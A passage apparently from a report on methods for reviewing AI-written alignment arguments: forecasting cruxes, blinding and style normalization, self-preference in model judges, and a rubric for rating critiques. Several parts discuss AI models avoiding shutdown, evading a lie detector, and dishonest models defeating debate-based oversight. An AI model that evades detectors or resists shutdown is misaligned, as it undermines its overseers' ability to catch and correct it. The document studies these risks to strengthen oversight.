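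The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions only partly explain that small drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. If nobody had asked for their reasons, it would have looked as if the discussions had persuaded them.

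One of the best cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group, would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

They also scored how informative each crux was to a single person. A good crux has to be uncertain and has to matter. The sceptics said they would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but they gave this a chance of about 0.2%, so they expected to learn little from it. The score weights each possible change of mind by its probability:

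value of C = P(C) × D(P(H if C)) + P(not C) × D(P(H if not C)),

where D(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far a new probability q is from the present one, p. Dividing by the highest possible value, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Take someone who thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely, and a crux with a 35% chance of coming true that would raise this to 28%. The crux removes about 2% of their uncertainty. For the median participant in each group, the single best question removed about 5% (concerned) or 10% (sceptics).

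By the same formula, the reviewer's three cruxes for the detector memo would remove about 31%, 7% and 6%. Real reviewers may not do so well, but an argument's premises should make better cruxes than events in 2030 do for a catastrophe by 2100, because a premise bears more directly on its conclusion. The formula also implies that the reviewer should spend most of their time on the first crux.

The project turned up several questions to avoid as cruxes. Two popular ones, whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing before deployment, made no difference to the median participant in either group. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is a poor crux for a reviewer because it doesn't help them assess the argument, and their colleagues may have been persuaded by the same memo. It may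 still be a sensible question for other purposes, since a respected colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something.

The wording of the questions mattered too. One participant said that forecasting whether AI models would pursue resources and self-preservation was nearly meaningless because the answer depended so heavily on who was judging. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that participants pictured different events. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically met the definition.

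Nobody knows yet which group was right, so the lack of movement is hard to interpret. The sceptics may have resisted weak arguments or ignored sound ones, and their recorded forecasts would look the same in both cases. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's March 2024 summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, thought that an argument which fails to move people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. Another suggested that the concerned side needs longer arguments because it is predicting a break with history.

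### Committing in advance in science

A registered report is a stricter form of advance commitment, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before the researchers have any results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

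Only part of that very large difference is relevant here. Researchers who register a plan can't change their hypothesis after seeing the data, much as a reviewer who records their cruxes can't quietly replace them after reading. But registered reports also stop journals from rejecting negative results, and a reviewer's list has no similar effect. Many of the registered reports were also replications, and the researchers may have picked findings they doubted.

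Adversarial collaborations in psychology usually end with both sides adjusting their views a little. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often learned in more detail when each side's account holds. One team discovered that its own choice of analysis had caused part of the conflict. One scholar said that both sides had changed their opinion after realizing they should have measured something they hadn't. A crux list has to leave room for unlisted considerations like this. The sample is favorable because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

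The disputed question may also be too broad. Two preregistered studies of 6,181 Americans, reported in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes, 2025), tested three rival hypotheses about which political groups are least responsive to evidence. According to the paper's subtitle, the answer depends on the question. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that "the detector works" is true of one kind of lie but false of another should split the crux in two.

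None of this research tested whether people resist AI-written arguments. Registered reports show that committing in advance changes what researchers disclose, and adversarial collaborations show what happens when people who disagree work together. An experiment could test this more directly by planting flaws in AI-written arguments and comparing how often readers catch them with and without a crux list.

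### Letting models look for the crux

A reviewer can miss a crux, and models may be able to help. In debate, neither AI system can change its answer, so each does best by persuading the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a paper presented in July 2026, tried letting the models change their minds. Their method adapts double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the claim that divides them. It works like this:

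1. Two expert models answer a question separately. The process continues if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning and lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict it records which side has the better argument.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
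4. The models repeat the last two steps until they agree, for at most five rounds.
5. A weaker model, acting as the judge, reads their final positions and picks an answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested this method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly in the sciences, where one expert model had started out right and the other wrong. Judges using the method chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two experts, 49.2% after a debate and 19.6% without any help. It beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of test, judge and pair of experts.

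These results are less impressive than they look. Because one of the two answers was always right, choosing at random would score 50%, so the debates gave the judges no useful information beyond the two candidate answers. Always trusting the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than the new method. Jiang and colleagues partly address this with a second experiment, in which they balanced the questions so that each expert was right about half the time. The new method then averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations and beat debate in 11.

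The judges also rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepted it. This happened on more than a third of the questions. The experts' stated confidence didn't help, because it averaged roughly 70% whether they were right or wrong. With one pair of experts, stronger judges did about three points better with debate, perhaps because they could learn from the disagreement.

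Jiang and colleagues assume that the expert models follow their instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that their method, like debate, is vulnerable if a model is dishonest. This is a serious limitation for alignment arguments, because a model's honesty may be what is in dispute. The method also needs an initial disagreement, and two models with similar training may both rate the detector memo as fine.

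A reviewer can still use the list of conflicts without trusting the agreement that follows. Before reading the memo, they could ask two models from different developers whether its conclusion is true, and check any conflicts for cruxes they had missed. The reviewer should write their own list first, so that they don't overlook a crux just because both models did.

### Whether writing a belief down entrenches it

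Someone who has written "20%" may feel they have to defend it. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) found evidence for this in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They asked students to compare the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgment went along with the group much less often than students who had written nothing.

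Sticking to a written answer helped in that experiment because the group was wrong, but it would do harm if the argument were sound. If readers became equally resistant to sound and unsound arguments, the likelihood ratio would not change.

More recent evidence suggests that the effect is small, at least in surveys. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies comparing experiments that ask for people's opinions before and after they see some material with experiments that ask only afterwards. The two designs tended to give the same results. Recording an opinion doesn't prevent people from changing it. Participants in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues rated their agreement first and still moved by several points. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people also gave their opinion before and after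 a debate. Those who thought their opponent was an AI shifted towards their opponent's position more than those who thought it was human, although the shift may have caused the belief.

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, participants recorded their forecasts and then hardly changed them. We can't conclude that recording the forecasts caused this, because the organizers had picked people who disagreed strongly and there was no comparison group that kept its forecasts private.

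Survey respondents have little invested in their answers, but a specialist may have a reputation to protect, so keeping the first record private until the review is over seems wise. The list of findings also helps, because it commits the reviewer to changing their mind as well as to standing firm. The reviewer of the detector memo wrote that the first crux would go to 60% if small models trained with the penalty stopped lying. If the memo had contained that experiment, with a check that didn't rely on the detector, the reviewer would have had to raise the conclusion from 20% to 35%, even if they had grown attached to the first number.

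## Hiding the author and evening out the style

After recording their beliefs and cruxes, the reviewer can read the argument. The author's name and the writing style can both sway the verdict, though neither affects whether the reasoning is sound. Blinding hides who or what wrote the argument, and so removes the author's name and reputation. Style normalization rewrites all the texts under review in one style and format without changing their content, which removes differences in fluency, formatting and tone, and some of the differences in length.

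Researchers often combine hiding the author's identity (blinding) with rewriting arguments in a uniform style, but a reviewer should decide on each separately. Blinding carries little risk because it leaves the wording almost untouched, while rewriting can damage the argument. But blinding alone may not hide much, since a judge may recognize a model by its prose.

### How to blind a review

A coordinator who will not judge the arguments does the following:

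1. Collect at least one other argument on the same question, by a person or a different model working from the same instructions. If one model wrote every text in the pile, there is nothing to hide.
2. Remove names, affiliations, file metadata and remarks that reveal the author, such as "in our earlier memo". Give each text a random code and keep the key.
3. Tell the judges that a model may have written any of the texts.
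4. Collect the verdicts. Then ask each judge to guess who wrote each text, how sure they are and what gave it away.
5. Reveal the authors only when all of this is on record.

Asking judges to guess who wrote each text checks whether the blinding worked. If people wrote half the texts and models the other half, a judge who can't tell them apart will be right about half the time. But a short test gives only a rough estimate. Ten correct guesses out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 30% and 70%, and 50 out of 100 narrow that to between 40% and 60%. The judges' reasons also matter, because if they correctly guessed that a text was the AI's because it was weaker, they may have noticed a real difference in quality rather than a flaw in the blinding.

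The coordinator should also compare the scores of texts that judges believed were AI-written with the scores of the rest, because a judge can mark a text down for its supposed author even when the guess is wrong.

The clearest evidence that names sway experts comes from academic peer review. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the co-author's. In *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) gave each paper at a computer science conference two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Those who could were more favorable to famous authors and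 top institutions.

Both studies show that an author's name can greatly change an expert's verdict. Neither had an independent measure of the papers' quality, so neither shows that blind reviewers made better decisions. The name of a highly regarded model might have the same effect as a laureate's, but the reviewers in these studies saw only human names.

### What an AI label does to human readers

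Learning that an AI wrote a message seems to affect members of the public much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label reduced this by about one point compared with the human label (95% confidence interval: a 2.9-point reduction to a 0.8-point increase). The labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

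Other studies disagree. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found the same arguments significantly less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. In another, people rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The debate experiment with GPT-4 described earlier pointed the other way. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that raters have little preference between AI and human writing when the texts are unlabeled.

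*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) is the smallest of these studies and reports the largest effect. De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 informal debates, some between a person and a language model and some between two models. They turned the transcripts into audio with two similar male voices and played them to three groups of listeners. Listeners who didn't know that an AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and 35% for those who knew which. Listeners in the two informed groups often said that the AI's involvement had not affected their choice of winner.

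Each group had only five people, so one or two easily persuaded listeners could account for much of the difference. The result also doesn't show whether the wary listeners became better at telling strong arguments from weak ones or resisted them all.

Still, the study suggests a way around one problem with blinding. If readers are more careful with a text they know to be AI-written, hiding the author could make them less careful. But listeners who knew only that an AI was among the speakers were as hard to persuade as those who knew which speaker it was. A general warning, as in step 3 above, may therefore keep judges careful without telling them which text to distrust.

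### How to normalize style

Normalization needs more people than blinding, because somebody has to make sure that the rewritten argument is still the same argument.

1. Before any rewriting, one person lists the argument's claims. Each entry includes the claim's numbers, conditions and hedges, and the other claims it supports.
2. A model that neither wrote nor will judge any of the texts rewrites all of them to fit one template, including those already close to it. It may change only wording and formatting.
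3. A second person, who has seen neither the original nor the first list, lists the claims in the rewritten version.
4. The coordinator compares the lists, looking for claims that have disappeared, appeared or changed in strength, and corrects the rewrite by hand.
5. People who know the subject but aren't judging this review try to guess who wrote each rewritten text.

The fullest early design of this kind is in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). They recruited 104 natural language processing researchers, of whom 49 wrote an idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, following the same instructions and template, which ran from a title and problem statement to a fallback plan. They then had a language model convert every idea to one style, instructing it to change only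 wording and formatting and to keep every clarification and example, even those in brackets.

In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time. The first author also checked every human idea to make sure the rewriting had preserved its content.

Both checks leave room for doubt. The test was too small to rule out that experts do somewhat better than chance. The person who checked the content had predicted that the AI would beat the humans, which is a good reason to have someone else do it. The prompt also included an instruction that changed the substance, replacing any version of Claude or LLaMA named in an idea with the latest one. That was harmless for a research plan, but in an alignment argument it could turn a result about an old model into a claim about a new one. Length may also reveal the author. The human ideas averaged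 902 words and the AI ideas 1,186, and a rewriter that has to keep every detail can't close much of that gap.

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 and 4.84 out of 10) but gave the two groups similar overall scores (4.85 and 4.68). The design makes it hard to attribute the novelty gap to the reviewers' opinion of AI or to smoother prose, but whether the ratings were meaningful was tested only in a 2025 follow-up, in which researchers carried out the ideas. Even with names hidden and style evened out, the reviewers often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into halves and compared which ideas each half ranked near the top or bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

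The study also did not measure the effect of normalization, because no reviewers scored the same ideas in their original form. It does show that the procedure is practical with expert judges, and that a rewriter may be able to hide AI authorship from them.

People who rank language models often correct for style statistically instead. AlpacaEval, for example, has a judge model compare other models' answers, and the judge favors long ones. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues used a regression to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred at equal length. This raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's organizers have since published a similar correction for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The method can't be used on a single memo, since the regression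 needs many comparisons. It can also penalize merit, because some answers are longer when they have more substance.

Normalization doesn't change the number of checkable claims, the feature that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, because removing claims would change the content. For the same reason, any faithful rewrite would keep the detector memo's paragraph about novels and fraud, and readers might still get the impression that the paragraph answers the worry about evasion.

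### What rewriting can destroy

Language models tend to change an argument when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and all three changed it in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar.

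In one essay, a student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it reversed the premise, so that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but deleted the "perhaps". A judge who saw only the edited version would rightly reject the argument for a mistake the student never made.

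This test was harsher than a careful normalization would be. The models also had an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led them to improve more than the grammar, and Si and colleagues' prompt was much stricter. But *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports the same problem outside essays, where a model asked to reword factual claims sometimes changed what they meant.

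Hedges need the most care, because deleting a "probably" can make a sound argument unsound. A more careful version of the detector memo might have concluded that the penalty "will probably reduce the kinds of lies we tested for". A rewriter might shorten this to "the penalty reduces lying", which the evidence doesn't support.

A rewriter who is trying to help may make the opposite mistake, which is just as bad, and repair the argument by adding a claim to the memo that even a slight shift in the model's representations would be a significant drawback. The argument would then look complete, although nobody had given evidence for the new claim. Comparing the two lists of claims would expose both errors, which a quick read could easily miss.

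### Language models as judges

Blinding matters for model judges too, because models may favor text written by models. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between two products based on their descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-4 chose the product with the GPT-4 description 88% of the time. Human research assistants who didn't know who had written each description preferred GPT-4's only 28% of the time. With abstracts of scientific papers, the figures were much closer, at 77% for GPT-4 and 60% for the humans. Laurito and colleagues consider the result for abstracts inconclusive, since the model may have written better ones. The human comparison was small, and these models are now several generations old.

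Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, faces the same ambiguity, because a model that writes good answers should often prefer them. To find out whether a judge favors itself, researchers have to compare its rankings with those of other judges. In a test on medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. Two Qwen models rarely put their own answers above a competitor's, yet still ranked them higher than the outside judges did.

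Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and a competitor's was right. When they replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms, the judge recognized its own work less often and picked the correct answer more often.

They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew. They attribute this to the judge favoring the answer it agreed with once style no longer distinguished the two. This is a serious problem for conceptual arguments, because a model that wrongly believes evading a detector is hard will tend to favor a memo that assumes so, whatever its style.

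Some of this apparent bias may be poor judgment. A judge that can't answer a question will often fail to recognize the right answer, no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their reruns of earlier experiments, they attribute about nine-tenths of the self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. On the reading-comprehension test, this correction reduced Llama 4 Scout's measured bias from 35% to 6.5%, and two smaller models no longer showed any.

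Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed prose style. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a setting, and had each model pick the 20 most useful for a story. The models then scored one another's selections on a scale from 1 to 7. All the wording came from the list, so no model could recognize its own phrasing.

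After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found that the judges did not favor their own selections when there were no labels. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those two included, the main analysis found a small bias of about 0.2 points, but an analysis that let the bias vary by judge found no significant effect.

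Labels made more difference. The same selection scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, whether or not it was true. A developer can prevent this by leaving the author out of the judge's prompt.

The experiment also shows why blinding can never be complete. A simple classifier given only the ingredients a model had selected identified that model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An argument's author can probably be identified in the same way, from the examples they use, the objections they raise and the premises they take for granted. Style normalization can't remove these clues without changing the argument.

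When a model is the judge, it is safest to hide the author label and choose a judge that didn't write the argument, preferably one from another developer. Earlier studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favor other models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Judges from different developers can still share a mistaken belief, so choosing a judge from another developer helps with bias towards an author more than with correlated errors.

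### Worthless critiques with high scores

The experiment closest to alignment arguments is *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026). The researchers had a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rate critiques of arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI safety strategy, and compared its ratings with those of human experts. Among critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless (0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1), the untrained judge gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models, but to only 10% of those written by people.

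The numbers are small, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the polished style of the model-written critiques misled the judge. They come from one test set of 58 model-written and 42 human-written critiques, so the two rates amount to about 17 and 4 critiques. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from 5 to 35 percentage points.

The comparison is also uneven because the researchers filtered the model-written critiques with judge models before adding them to the dataset. The worthless critiques that remained were therefore more likely to be ones that judges overrate. The researchers think this effect was weak because the filtering wasn't aimed at Qwen in particular, but it could explain some of the gap. We can't tell from the experiment how much more a judge overrates *typical* model-written critiques than human-written ones. For a real review, the filtered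 critiques may be the more relevant sample, because an AI that writes an alignment memo has also been through training that rewards whatever its raters approve of.

The strongest evidence against the style explanation is that the untrained judge gave the critiques almost the same ratings after the researchers reworded them. If the high scores were due to fluent phrasing, rewording should have changed them. The judge was more likely responding to something that paraphrasing preserves. That might be the point the critique makes, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also be something superficial, such as an orderly structure or a familiar-sounding objection.

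Style normalization would therefore probably have done little for this judge. Training on the experts' ratings worked much better. The trained judge gave none of the worthless critiques in that test set a score of 0.9 or more, whoever had written them. It also ranked critiques more accurately, which stricter scoring alone couldn't explain, and it kept most of this improvement on paraphrased critiques. A human judge may be more sensitive to wording than Qwen was, so this result is a reason to test normalization on the intended judges before adopting it.

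Such a test could use the planted flaws described earlier. Judges would read sound and flawed alignment arguments in their original form, blinded, or both blinded and normalized. None of the studies above did this, so we have no likelihood ratio for either safeguard on alignment arguments. The evidence for blinding comes from peer review and from the effect of labels on model judges. Normalization has weaker support, and its risks are better documented.

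### When the author is evidence

Blinding discards some relevant information. If one model's arguments have held up much better than another's, a judge has a reason to place more trust in the first model's next argument. How the author worked matters too, for instance whether the memo was its only draft or the most convincing of 50.

The solution is to use the author's track record only after the blind verdict. Suppose that 60% of one model's past arguments turned out to be sound and 20% of another's (the figures are invented), and that acceptance in a blind review has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Acceptance then raises the odds that the better model's argument is sound from 1.5 to 5.25, a probability of 84%. For the other model, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.875, or 47%. The track record enters this calculation once, as the starting probability. A judge who knew the author while reading would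 probably also be more lenient with the trusted model's text, which would count the record twice.

Once the judge has recorded a blind probability, the coordinator reveals the author, the number of drafts and how someone chose among them. The judge may then revise that probability, giving a one-sentence reason, as they would for a new crux. "This model has a good record" is an acceptable reason only if the record concerns similar questions. A model may have an excellent record in programming, where tests expose its mistakes, but no record on whether today's honesty tests predict how future systems will behave.

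## Scoring the argument against a rubric

Even with the author hidden and the style evened out, a reviewer's single overall verdict may reflect what they already thought of the conclusion. A rubric splits the verdict into smaller questions, such as how much the argument depends on a premise and how badly an objection damages that premise. Reviewers who disagree about the conclusion might still agree on the answers to these questions.

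*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduces LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset built on this idea. The paper's main example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. Alice proposes the theory, and Bob could object in two ways. He could say that consequences aren't all that matters, because our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem also depend on how an outcome comes about, or that the theory has difficulty with infinite amounts of well-being.

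Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is correct, for example, but its supporters and opponents can agree that the objection about consequences threatens more of the theory and that the objection about infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice limited her proposal to finite cases. The quality of an objection therefore depends on the text it attacks, so Cooper and colleagues have raters judge each objection against a particular text.

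### The seven scores

Each item in LMCA has a position text, a critique that tries to refute it, and people's ratings of the critique. The version in the paper has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Rating a short critique of a short position took 5 to 15 minutes on average. Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

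| Score | What it measures | What a 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false | The position would collapse |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | It contains no false claims |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down the meaning | The meaning is precise, even if the text is hard going |
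| Dead weight | How much of the text adds no argument, explanation or relevant information | All of it is padding |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point | It makes only one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is well made |

Several of the rules work against common ways of sounding convincing. "X is wrong" gets the same strength as "X may not hold" if the reasons are the same. Appeals to authority add no strength. A critique with one good argument and nine bad ones refutes the position as much as the good argument would alone, but gets a lower correctness score. The last rule matters most for AI-written text, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade largely by making many claims.

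A critique that makes only the vague complaint that the position "does not justify its claims" gets zero for strength. One that names a specific unsupported claim scores a little, or more if the claim was already doubtful. To score well, a critique usually has to give a reason to think the claim is false.

### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Strength times centrality is the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a text argues that X is 50% likely, that Y is independently 50% likely, and that either one would establish Z, which makes Z 75% likely. If X were false, Z would fall to 50%, losing a third of its probability, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that halves the probability of X has a strength of 1/2. The product is

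1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

A direct calculation gives the same result. With X at 25%, the probability of Z is 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, which is one-sixth less than 75%.

Raters often can't tell how to divide a critique's merit between centrality and strength. Suppose a critic says that the detector in the detector memo was tested only in English, and that a detector limited to English is useless. Almost all of the developer's users write in English. One rater thinks the critique targets the claim that the detector is useful. The memo depends on that claim, but the critique barely damages it, so the rater gives centrality 1 and strength 0.1. Another rater thinks the target is the claim that the detector works in every language, and gives centrality 0.1 and strength 1 because the critique refutes that claim but the memo barely depends on it. Both products are 0.1, so the raters agree about how much the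 critique weakens the memo. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so often that they compare raters only on the product.

### A critique that blames the wrong premise

Many philosophers hold that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. One position in the dataset claims to have found a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
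2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the text, both premises are purely descriptive, so the argument gets from "is" to "ought".

Two of the critiques begin by granting that the argument is logically valid but denying that it bridges the gap. The reason given in one is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". It reads well, but three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. In the other, the problem is premise 2. For the argument to work, "everything she believes is true" has to include the moral claim that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

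Premise 1 only reports a belief. Someone who thinks moral obligations don't exist can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one, but would then have to reject premise 2. The raters gave both critiques full marks for centrality and full or nearly full marks for clarity, so the large difference came from strength and correctness. The bad critique is also right that the argument fails, so a reader who asked only whether they agreed with it would probably accept it.

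Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9, one of its largest errors on the dataset. In its written reasoning, it recognized that premise 1 describes a belief, but then claimed that the content of the belief contains a hidden "ought", and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing models some rated examples beforehand made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

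A reviewer of the detector memo could make the same kind of mistake by rejecting it because the detector misses 4% of lies. Rejecting the memo would be right, but if the developer then built a detector that catches 99%, the reviewer would have no objection left, even though the memo still wouldn't show that a slight shift is hard to learn.

### How far raters agree

Cooper and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the rater, using 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all the critiques, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing each other's scores. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and also in writing. They could revise their scores in response to a point about the argument, but not merely because others disagreed.

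The distance between two sets of ratings is a weighted average of the differences between their scores, with half the weight on the overall score. It runs from 0 for identical ratings to 1 for opposite extremes. Across the 52 critiques, the raters' first scores were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the average of everyone's final scores, and their final scores were between 0.058 and 0.069 from it. Scores from GPT-5, the best model tested, were 0.169 from that average.

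The first scores are better evidence of agreement, because people may converge for social reasons during hours of discussion, whatever their instructions. Each person's final scores also count towards the average.

Some of the improvement didn't require discussion. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her own scores, which reduced her distance to the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also look at ratings by the best models, but thought they helped much less than the rechecking. So a reviewer working alone has good reason to score an argument twice.

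There is less evidence for the central idea, that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues mention one critique whose strength the raters largely agreed on, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Cooper and colleagues also found that differences in how raters read the texts caused much more disagreement than disputes over conclusions did. Other large gaps between scores arose because raters differed over how much detail a refutation needs, or misjudged what share of a critique was true when estimating it by eye.

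Discussion brought nearly all the large disagreements to within 0.3. Three stayed large, each for a different reason:

- **Interpretation.** The raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- **Intuition.** One position says that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. The four published overall scores range from 0.35 to 0.78, and the dispute was over how compelling the comparison is.
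- **What the author already knows.** Another position wants the state to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The scores range from 0.13 to 0.70. If anyone who proposes forced relocation must already have considered this right, the critique tells them nothing new, and the rubric calls such a point "priced in".

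Reviewers of alignment arguments will often face this last problem. For example, anyone who writes a memo about training an honest model knows that results on today's models may not carry over to more capable ones. One reviewer might therefore dismiss that objection as already taken into account, while another takes it seriously because the memo never answers it. Cooper and colleagues think that texts with more background would prevent many such disputes. A coordinator could give every reviewer the same list of known objections and say which ones the memo has to answer.

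Small differences in the middle of the scale mean little. When raters gave strengths between about 0.2 and 0.8 that differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes could find no concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, they usually could find one, even for a gap as small as 0.01 versus 0.1.

All of this agreement comes from a small group of connected raters. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the other raters were three co-authors and two people the paper thanks for their help. They may share intuitions that other specialists would reject, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. The rating test shows that the scores are fairly repeatable within this group, but not that they are right. It also didn't compare reviewers with and without the rubric, so it gives no likelihood ratio.

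Except in some early ratings, the raters couldn't see who wrote a critique, but they could often tell when a model had written it. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the team are almost always strong, so a judge could do well on the dataset by recognizing writing styles. The dataset is also rather far removed from reviewing alignment research, because the raters scored critiques rather than whole research arguments, and at first only a small minority of the critiques concerned AI safety or decision theory.

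### Whether models can do the scoring

The models in the 2025 paper were mediocre judges. One test measured how often a model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the human rater had scored far apart. Random guessing had an error of 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146 and GPT-5 0.080. By mean squared error, only a few frontier models predicted the human overall scores better than giving every critique the dataset's average of just over 0.3. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference and sometimes hurt its performance. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the skill doesn't transfer.

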